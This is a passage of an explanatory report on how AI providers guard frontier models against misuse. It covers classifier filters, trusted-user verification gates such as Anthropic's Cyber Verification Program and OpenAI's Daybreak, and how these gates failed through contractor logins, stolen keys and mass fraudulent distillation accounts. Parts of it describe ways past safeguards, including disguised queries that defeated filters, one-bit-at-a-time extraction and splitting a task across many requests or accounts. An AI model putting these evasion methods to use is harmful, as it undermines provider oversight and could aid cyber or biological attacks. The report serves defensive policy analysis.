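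They conclude that filters without access to a model's internals cannot make it safe. If that is right, it favours probes over filters that only read text. But a probe may still miss some misuse, and a proof that a filter can fail doesn't show how often it does.

### What an imperfect filter costs an attacker

A filter that an attacker can eventually defeat may still be useful if defeating it takes enough time, skill or money. Some theoretical attacks take a lot of work. Glukhov and colleagues show that a user could extract a forbidden text one binary digit at a time, even if the filter allowed only two possible answers. At eight digits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 requests, and a provider would probably notice so many strange questions from one customer.

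Disguising a request to get past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very difficult science questions, which it normally answered with 74.2% accuracy. When they disguised the questions and answers with two of the methods that had defeated the older filters, accuracy fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker without expert knowledge would have trouble telling which answers were wrong. But the size of the drop depended on the method, so a better disguise might reduce accuracy even less.

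Small losses add up over a long project. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process in which every step must succeed. With full help from an unprotected model, a novice has a 95% chance at each step. With the prototype's filters in place, they assume that the attacker gets full help 60% of the time and partial help, with a 50% chance of success, the other 40%. The average chance per step is then

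0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

For a ten-step process, the chance of completion falls from 60% to 7%. For a 50-step process, it falls by a factor of about 100,000 in the team's simulation.

That number depends heavily on the assumption that each step gets one independent try. Real people notice failures, ask again and look things up elsewhere. But the 60% figure comes from the most successful participant in the public test, so most attackers would probably do worse. The team calls the calculation an illustration, and it is more useful for explaining why partial barriers matter than for estimating how much they matter.

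Providers can make it harder to divide a task into separate requests by looking at many requests together. Questions about a virus's surface proteins, how to grow it and how to spread particles in air might each be innocent, but few people have reason to ask all of them in one week. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem, with measures such as monitoring users and controlling access, but they did not test how well monitoring would detect a divided task. Anthropic requires most customers with relaxed cybersecurity safeguards to let it keep their data so that it can monitor for misuse. By default, it also requires that people be able to review what its automated systems flag.

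Judging a whole account can be unfair to honest customers. When OpenAI introduced its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programmer whose account looked suspicious could lose access to the model until they verified their identity. Because verification would not suit everyone, OpenAI planned to judge individual requests instead in most cases. The programmer could then keep using the model for other work, but a check on one request can miss a pattern that takes weeks to appear. A group can also evade account monitoring, like per-account quotas, by spreading its questions over many accounts.

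## Trusted-user gates: how providers verify people and what that establishes

When a vaccine researcher and an attacker ask a model the same question, the provider needs information from outside the conversation to tell them apart. With a trusted-user gate, the provider collects this information in advance. Applicants might show a passport, name an employer or describe a project, and the provider decides which models they may use and how strictly to filter their requests.

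### What a gate can check

Providers can check a person's identity, affiliation or qualifications, declared purpose, and account security. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes Claude's safeguards for approved security professionals, checks all four.

To confirm identity, Anthropic asks applicants for a government-issued photo ID, not a photocopy, and may ask for a live selfie. The selfie links the document to the person taking it, which makes a stolen passport scan less useful. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. The provider then knows whom to hold responsible for the account, but not what that person plans to do with it.

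Evidence of affiliation or qualifications adds a third party's judgement. For example, a firm that specialises in penetration testing can apply for the programme's middle tier with a recognised testing accreditation or recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of work for a client. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm with the issuer and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

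This evidence is harder to fake than a name. But a certificate in breaking into computers also shows skill that would make an attacker more dangerous. The provider is assuming that most people with such certificates have lawful jobs and don't want to lose them.

Applicants also describe their security work and how they will use Claude. An in-house red team, which attacks its own employer's systems to test them, must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. An applicant can easily lie about this, but the provider can later compare the declaration with what the customer does. If a hospital says it will test its own scheduling server and then starts probing a bank, the provider has grounds to act even if each request looks like normal security work.

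Account security requirements are meant to keep an account in the hands of the person the provider approved. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. From December 15, 2026, even the lowest tier must use a phishing-resistant form, which a fake login page can't capture and reuse. That tier will also no longer allow long-lived API keys, which let software connect without anyone logging in. Anthropic accepts the organisation's word on many of these controls but enforces some in software. On its developer platform, a customer's workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements.

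None of these checks proves intent. A person can pass all of them while planning harm, or start planning it later, for example after a bribe or a quarrel with an employer. An identity check establishes only who is using the model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that before widening access, the company also wants more confidence about which systems the user is targeting and whether anyone has authorised the work.

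### What the provider gets instead of proof

Wybitul expects cheap identity checks mainly to deter misuse and leave an audit trail. An amateur who would request ransomware from a throwaway account may decide not to do so from one linked to their passport. State-backed hackers have less to fear, because the police who could use the record probably can't reach them.

A record is useful only if it connects a person to what they did, so the provider has to keep the user's requests and the model's answers as well as the user's name. Investigators can then trace a harmful output to someone they can question. Tracing comes too late to prevent the first attack, but the provider might still be able to warn the owner of a targeted system about the flaw the attacker found.

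Verification also makes withdrawing access more effective. An anonymous user can replace a closed account within minutes, but a verified user would need a new identity and, at the higher levels, a new company with some history and certified staff. Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Narrowing access is useful when the evidence is ambiguous, because a customer who moves down a tier can keep working.

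### Ten thousand applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a gate and 100 of them are malicious. The gate admits 90% of the legitimate applicants and 5% of the malicious ones.

| Applicants | Apply | Admitted | Turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 9,900 | 8,910 | 990 |
| Malicious | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,915 | 1,085 |

The gate reduces the malicious share from 1% of applicants to about 0.06% of the people admitted. It also rejects 990 legitimate applicants, who make up more than 90% of everyone it rejects.

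The general formula for the malicious share after the gate is

*ma* / (*ma* + (1 − *m*)*g*),

where *m* is the malicious share of applicants, *a* is the share of malicious applicants whom the gate admits, and *g* is the share of legitimate applicants whom it admits. It is easier to see what matters by comparing the two groups directly. There is one malicious applicant for every 99 legitimate ones at the start. The gate multiplies this ratio by *a*/*g*, which is 0.05/0.9, or 1/18. Afterwards there is one malicious user for every 1,782 legitimate ones.

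Turning away legitimate applicants does not contribute to this result. If the gate had admitted all 9,900 of them and the same five malicious applicants, the malicious share would have been slightly lower, at 0.05%. A stricter gate makes the admitted group safer only if it deters or rejects malicious applicants at a higher rate than legitimate ones.

Adding a second check with the same error rates would leave 8,019 legitimate users and, on average, a quarter of one malicious user. This assumes the two checks fail independently, which is unlikely because a group that can buy a convincing identity can probably also register a company and hire someone with a certificate.

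The five malicious people who get through are also unlikely to be typical. If 90 of the 100 are amateurs, of whom the gate admits 1%, and ten belong to well-funded groups, of whom it admits 40%, the total is still about five, but four of them come from the well-funded groups. A gate can therefore remove most malicious users but a smaller part of the danger. On the other hand, the table leaves out everyone who didn't apply because they didn't want to give their name.

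### Wybitul's proposal

In these examples, a person either has access or doesn't. In 2025, Wybitul proposed a finer-grained system in which users prove something about themselves only when they ask about a sensitive subject.

The provider begins by dividing such subjects into content categories with the help of experts. Biology already has biosafety levels for laboratories and policies on dual-use research, but these classify whole organisms or projects, which is too coarse for single questions. The experts would therefore break work on a dangerous pathogen, for example, into parts such as obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and running the specialised equipment. They would judge how often knowledge of each part serves harmless and harmful purposes, and assign each part a risk level. Wybitul takes some encouragement from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists both controlled chemicals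 and their ingredients.

The provider then decides what verification each category requires. In Wybitul's example, basic biology is open to everyone. Instructions for CRISPR, a gene-editing method, are moderate-risk and require an identity check. Questions about the surface proteins of viruses are high-risk and require a biosafety certification. Commercial identity services charge a one-time fee of under $2 per user, so checking all 10,000 applicants in the invented example would cost less than $20,000. For the high-risk categories, the provider would rely on certificates that governments already issue.

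As the model generates an answer, a classifier decides whether it belongs to a restricted category. If it does, the system checks whether the user holds the right credential and, if so, gives them the answer. Of the several classifier designs Wybitul considers, the most practical is a separate filter like Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, adapted to recognise categories.

How the system treats users without the required verification depends on the risk and on how confident the classifier is. If the classifier is confident, the system refuses and names the verification that would unlock the answer. In a borderline case, the system could let the model finish, record the exchange in more detail and run another safety review before showing the answer. Users who repeatedly run into restrictions could face tighter ones.

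Wybitul argues that verifying users can improve on existing filters without reducing safety, as long as the provider requires verification only for questions it would otherwise refuse. A chemist who used to get a refusal can now prove their credentials. Unlike a blanket refusal, however, verification lets some attackers through, so the argument holds only if the checks are strict enough to keep that number very small. Wybitul accepts this and leaves it to the provider to set the requirements accordingly.

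Gating questions that models now answer freely is harder to justify because it would burden honest users, though it would also stop attackers without credentials from collecting harmless-looking pieces of a dangerous project. To estimate the burden, Wybitul imagined a badly calibrated system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens. He took a public dataset of a million anonymised Claude.ai conversations, grouped by topic, and added up the topics whose names contained terms such as "virus", "microb" or "immune". These made up 0.85% of the conversations, while biology of any kind made up 2.98%.

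The estimate is probably too high in one respect, because the list of terms also included "neuro" and "cell", which match a lot of biology unrelated to pathogens. But the conversations came only from free and Pro accounts, and leaving out companies and laboratories that use the model through the API may have lowered the estimate. The average also doesn't show which users would be most affected. A gate that affects 0.85% of all conversations could affect nearly everything a microbiologist asks, although verification would interrupt them only once if it worked well.

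Wybitul presents the system as a high-level proposal and did not build or test it. No one had shown that a classifier could sort answers into such categories reliably. He also warns that linking real names to questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched a gate for security work in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that restrictions on dual-use requests had caused trouble for honest security workers. It also expected many models with similar abilities to become widely available soon, some of them open-weight, and wanted defenders to have its strongest tools first.

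In May 2026, the programme had three levels. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware or checking that a fix works. A smaller group, mainly defenders of critical infrastructure, could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to be even more permissive.

OpenAI published a comparison of responses to the same prompts at these levels. In one example, the user asked for a working demonstration of a publicly known software flaw and its documentation. At the standard level, the system flagged the conversation as a possible security risk, or the model declined and offered something safer, such as a tool that checks whether a program is affected. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote both.

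Another prompt was to try the attack on a live server. GPT-5.5 declined, even for verified defenders, but offered to help them check systems they owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to carry out the attack and reported success on a local test system.

The published request to attack the live server included no evidence that the user had permission, so at the highest level OpenAI was relying on its earlier checks of the customer and on monitoring afterwards. Because OpenAI chose these examples itself, they show the intended difference between levels but not how consistently the models keep to it.

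OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Customers who passed the stricter checks mainly gained broader permissions. The company said that even verified defenders could not get help with stealing credentials or attacking other people's systems.

The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes Daybreak Blue as the recommended tier for most defenders, with general-purpose models whose safeguards OpenAI has adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red is for authorised penetration testing and advanced research on software flaws. Its model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, reportedly found two unknown flaws in the browser software V8, one of which Google later fixed, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*.

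GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced on November 5, 2026, sits above these. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first, because of concerns that it could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* states that GPT-6 Cyber needs its own approval, separate from Daybreak Red membership, and that its API by default accepts connections only from network addresses on an approved list. Under that default, someone who stole an API key would also need a way into the customer's network.

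OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model as a major advance in finding and fixing flaws, so this gate controls who gets greater ability as well as what users are permitted to do. OpenAI also trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. Checks on customers can't ensure this, since even an honest tester's model may enter systems that the tester has no right to access.

The same programme controls access to some functions of OpenAI's main model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026), OpenAI limited the released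 version to defensive uses and planned to open its more advanced functions in stages through Daybreak.

Both individuals and organisations can apply to Daybreak, and OpenAI sets requirements for how they secure their accounts. According to OpenAI, approved users of the Codex app, a programming tool, still have to switch on reduced refusals for a request, because the switch is off by default. An approved engineer who leaves it off while working on a website therefore has the same safeguards as anyone else. This limits accidents more than deliberate misuse, since anyone who takes over the account can presumably turn the switch on.

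### From Project Glasswing to the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. On April 7, 2026, it gave some large technology and security companies a preview of Claude Mythos, its most advanced model, so that they could look for flaws in their own software (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). The program, Project Glasswing, started with about 50 partners, including Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*.

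The company chose these partners because their software is important. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before it got access. The provider has little doubt about who such partners are, and its main worry is whether they can keep their access safe.

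The partners found many flaws. CyberScoop reports that Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had found in a previous version. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that the partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities by July. The numbers, which come from a survey of some of the partners, are good evidence that access helped defenders, but they can't show whether admitting more users would have let attackers in.

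The gate covered 200 organisations, but Anthropic estimated in its June announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. It also acknowledged that it did not have safeguards strong and precise enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later it announced Claude Fable 5, a version for general use. Its filters blocked all dual-use security work, so they did not have to separate good security work from bad with much precision.

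In August, Anthropic began letting business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code without using the model directly, so they still couldn't ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model themselves, and that the risk is much lower if they receive only a specific result, such as a suggested patch.

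Until October 6, 2026, Anthropic ran a programme, separate from Glasswing, that relaxed the safeguards on its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. It merged the two programmes that day. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most security work, so professionals who need more access have to apply for one of three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

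| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, developing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
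| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The checks become more demanding from left to right. Two days leave little time to investigate applicants, so Defense Access depends mostly on the identity check and applicants' statements about themselves. Red Team Access adds the proofs of professional standing, and the organisation must attest that it runs background checks. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation in depth together with the US government. Applicants must show that they are allowed to test such systems and explain what they can't do in the tier below. Members of Glasswing moved into this tier without a new review for current models.

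The caps on users matter because the provider verifies an organisation but relies on it to choose the individual users. In the two upper tiers, an organisation may add only members of the team named in its application. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its cap, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the cap.

Anthropic can also turn down an organisation that is exactly what it claims to be. According to the October version of its help page, it may do so because the organisation's main business has nothing to do with defence against cyberattacks, or because the organisation operates where a government could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on. These judgements concern an applicant's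 business, location and customers, so more complete documents won't change them.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Security firms, which used to compete mainly on staff, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. A firm that Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but it may lose work to an approved competitor in the meantime.

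### Watching the people inside

Anthropic's programme relies heavily on monitoring approved customers because the gate can't establish their intent. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept the prompts and outputs of Mythos-class models for 30 days on every platform (*Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*). In the Cyber Verification Program, only customers who already have an exemption for those models can avoid data retention.

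Security teams have good reason to dislike this. A record of a bank's work with the model, for example, might list flaws the bank has not yet fixed, which an attacker could exploit. To address this concern, Anthropic's system keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls while still checking it for misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) argues that some checking is necessary because thieves have used credentials stolen from business customers, and such use is hard to detect without monitoring. Bonifacic (2026) reported on November 23, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that business customers can now keep their prompts and responses on their own servers. The help page for the Cyber Verification Program still lists this option as upcoming.

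The requirement that people be able to review flagged activity also limits where customers can use the programme. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock doesn't yet support such reviews, so for now only organisations with a retention exemption can use the programme there. Other customers have to use another platform, even if Anthropic has thoroughly verified them.

The gate would also lose much of its value if approved customers could resell what they get. By default, approval covers only work on an organisation's own code, products and systems. A security firm that wants to serve clients needs a separate approval for each service, and can be removed for serving them without it. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and review the results before the client receives them. The client never writes a prompt or sees the raw output. Constrained products also need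 separate approval, and Anthropic requires data retention for them. In each case, only people whom Anthropic or its approved customer has checked can steer the model.

### Biology and Google

Approval in the Cyber Verification Program relaxes only cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards in other fields, including biological research, apply in every tier, so a hospital whose security team has Red Team Access gets no extra help with virology. A gate for biological research could use the certificates that Wybitul suggests, but they would be weaker evidence about a particular request. A security tester can often name the system owner who authorised the test, whereas a biosafety certificate shows only that someone is qualified to handle a pathogen in a laboratory. The provider would still have to guess whether a question about that pathogen is part of their work there.

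In September, Google decided to offer Gemini 4 Argon only to a limited group, which put a trusted-user gate around the whole model. Google also sells access to Claude through its cloud, and Anthropic's gate applies there too. Customers of Google's Agent Platform can apply for any of the three tiers, but they have to link each project to Anthropic's verification system and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model they use. Without the shared data, Anthropic would be approving customers whose use of the model it couldn't see.

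## How gates fail: impostors let in, legitimate users shut out

A trusted-user gate admits some impostors and turns away some people with good reasons to use the model. The impostors who came to light in 2026 usually got in with a contractor's login, stolen keys, or ordinary accounts whose owners the provider had barely checked, rather than by fooling a strict identity check.

### A contractor's login

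In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview for its Project Glasswing partners. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

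One member of the forum worked for an Anthropic contractor and had credentials for that work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group used this access and guessed where the model was located. They based the guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, and it still had access when Bloomberg published the story. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, and said it had no indication of activity beyond the vendor or of any effect on its own systems. It didn't confirm what the group had done with the model. People with worse intentions could have used the same route.

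David Lindner, chief information security officer at the company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". Anthropic had chosen few partners, but thousands of people at those companies probably had access. Suppose that 5,000 people can use a model and that each has a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of leaking their access. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then

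1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^5,000,

or about 63%. Lindner also thought that if a random forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence for this, though a state intelligence service would certainly have had more resources than the forum.

### Twenty-four thousand accounts

A company can distil a rival's model by training its own on the rival model's answers, which takes a great many answers but no special permissions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting answers from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

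Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It believes the three companies got access through resellers, who run large networks of accounts and replace each one Anthropic closes. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. Some sent nearly identical requests, shared payment methods or were active at coordinated times. It identified the companies from technical data about the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

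None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with them and argued in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. Anthropic also said that other companies had corroborated some of its findings. Fortune (2026) described the dispute as part of a long debate about what separates fraud from standard industry practice. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, so its clearest complaint is about the false accounts.

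In response, Anthropic strengthened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, the routes that fraudsters had exploited most. People with little money or reputation also rely on these routes, so the stricter checks burden honest students and small companies too.

### What followed

The stricter checks did not end the campaigns. In June, as Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, reported, Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba. By September it had identified campaigns by seven Chinese companies since its first disclosure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives these numbers for five of them:

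| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The increase since February is uncertain, because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at detecting such traffic. But closing accounts clearly did not stop a determined company. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the Alibaba campaign's traffic quickly moved to another group. At its peak, the campaign collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

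Some companies may not have needed accounts of their own. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect such records. It also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. These customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi and didn't know they were bypassing Anthropic's restrictions.

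US security agencies have since made similar accusations. According to Caixin Global (2026), the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused six Chinese developers of extracting answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of these developers' strategy. Their accusations make it less likely that Anthropic invented or badly misread the pattern, although the US government has an interest in the dispute and may have relied partly on the companies' data.

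Some evidence suggests that a strict gate helps. Anthropic had observed no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only approved customers could use. But it might have missed some, and rivals could more easily target models open to everyone. Zhipu, for example, first tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Claude Fable 5, whose filters degraded the results. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

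Thieves can also steal a legitimate customer's access. Anthropic describes hackers, suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole companies' API keys for AI services and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A provider learns nothing about the thief by checking the key's owner, however carefully.

### What stronger logins can stop

Since September 1, 2026, OpenAI has guarded against stolen accounts by requiring individual members of its trusted-access programme for security work to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members who don't comply can still use ChatGPT, but only with standard access.

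When a user registers a passkey, the device creates a public key and a private key and gives the website only the public one. At each login, the website sends a random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature. The private key stays on the device, which signs only for the website where the user registered the passkey, so someone who sets up a fake login page gets nothing they can use on the real one.

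Anthropic will soon require phishing-resistant login even in its lowest tier, which guards against the same trick. Neither company's login rule protects a long-lived API key. Anyone who finds one in its owner's code can use it until the owner notices. Anthropic's separate decision to stop accepting such keys in its lowest tier addresses this risk. The hackers who used their stolen credential for three weeks would have gained little from one that expired after an hour, unless they could keep stealing new ones.

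Each measure deals with a different failure:

| Failure | Hardware passkey | No long-lived API keys | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief tricks a user into revealing a password | Prevents the login | No effect | No effect |
| A thief finds an old API key in a company's code | No effect | Prevents it | No effect |
| A reseller opens thousands of false accounts | Little effect | Little effect | Makes each account more expensive |
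| An approved user lends their access to others | Makes sharing harder | Makes sharing harder | Shows whose account it was |
| An approved user turns malicious | No effect | No effect | Leaves a name to investigate |

The Mythos incident belongs mostly in the fourth row. A passkey might have made it harder for the contractor's friends to log in from elsewhere, but the contractor could have logged in and typed their requests for them. To prevent that, Anthropic would have had to limit which models the contractor's account could access.

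No login method helps against an approved penetration tester who decides to rob a client, so the provider must rely on monitoring and the tester's fear of being caught.

Identity checks are most useful against resellers. Anthropic can now require a user to verify their identity if an account shows signs of resale or seems to operate from a country where it doesn't offer Claude, and it bans accounts that fail. Someone running 5,000 accounts would then need thousands of believable identities, which cost far more than email addresses. But resellers also use credentials stolen from real companies, and a check on the company would not reveal the theft.

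### Who gets shut out

Honest people sometimes can't meet these requirements. For example, a freelancer hired by a hospital to test its defences can't get beyond the lowest tier of Anthropic's programme, while an employee of an approved testing firm can get broader permissions for the same work.

Small organisations may have no certified testers and nobody with time to prepare an application. They may also need the help most. Lindner expects AI-assisted attacks to hit smaller companies disproportionately, because they may be unable to keep up as attacks grow more complex. The big companies that got Mythos first already had large security teams.

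A self-taught researcher may be very good at finding flaws but have no certificate or employer to prove it. The provider could instead look at the researcher's record of earning rewards from the many companies that pay outsiders to report flaws responsibly. But such a record is better evidence of skill than of honesty. One suspected ShinyHunters hacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same hacker had broken into and extorted.

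Other users are shut out because of where they live or work. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and it treats accounts operating from Russia and Iran as signs of abuse. One case in its September report involved a researcher who built a catalogue of venom molecules to design painkillers and antidepressants. The catalogue could also have helped someone design a paralysing toxin, and the work was part of a state-supported programme in a country whose compliance with weapons agreements had raised concerns. Anthropic banned the account in May 2026 for evading its regional restrictions. A chemist in the same country with no interest in weapons would have lost their account under the same rule.

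Anthropic's filters had let most of this work through because they are designed to keep novices from making known weapons. The company concluded from such cases that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. Such programmes would have to judge researchers partly by their institutions, so a researcher with peaceful aims at a distrusted institute might have no way to qualify.

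Blocking countries can also make impostors harder to find, because honest people there may turn to resellers to use Claude, and distillers can hide among the resellers' customers. In another of Anthropic's cases, a single account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had used it to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Opening the service to these countries would remove some of the resellers' business, but it would also let the accused companies sign up directly.

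### The privacy cost

People who qualify have to give up some privacy. Those who apply to OpenAI for access submit a government ID through Persona, a company that verifies identities. If the provider also keeps their prompts, its records can show who was investigating a flaw in which system. A leak of identities and prompts together would be worse than a leak of either alone, and users can't change their name and date of birth as they would a password.

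AI companies and their suppliers sometimes lose control of information. Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls that the public first learned of Mythos because a security lapse left details about it in an openly accessible database. The forum group later benefited from the theft at Mercor, a company working for the provider. Neither incident is known to have exposed customers' identity documents, but each outside identity service adds another place where information could leak.

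Even without a leak, the provider can learn a lot about its customers. Anthropic's account of the orthopoxvirus application describes the proposed experiments, the laboratory's facilities and the parts the customer asked Claude to write. In another case, Anthropic could see that a researcher had deliberately kept protein names vague in official progress reports. Anthropic argues that this visibility helps society defend itself because "researchers inadvertently disclose secrets" about potentially dangerous work. The same visibility might worry a drug company with an unpatented molecule.

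Anthropic has tried to reduce this drawback for business customers by combining zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026). It must still establish who the customer is, and the people with the least standing, such as independent researchers, may not have a business account.

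### The June 2026 restrictions

The US government used nationality as a gate on June 12, 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

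Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Some early users kept access to the older Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they included the security company Dragos and the network company Cisco, but that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access.

The government cited national security. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic said the letter contained no details, but that the administration feared hostile actors could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials had worried about such models since Anthropic warned that Mythos could find software flaws for hackers to exploit.

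The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's security team reportedly alerted the White House (InfoQ, 2026). InfoQ also quotes the White House adviser David Sacks as hoping that Anthropic would fix the problem and quickly return Fable to general release.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the Amazon report revealed any special danger. The company repeated the work with other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and those models found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the foreigners shut out by the order could still get everything in the report elsewhere.

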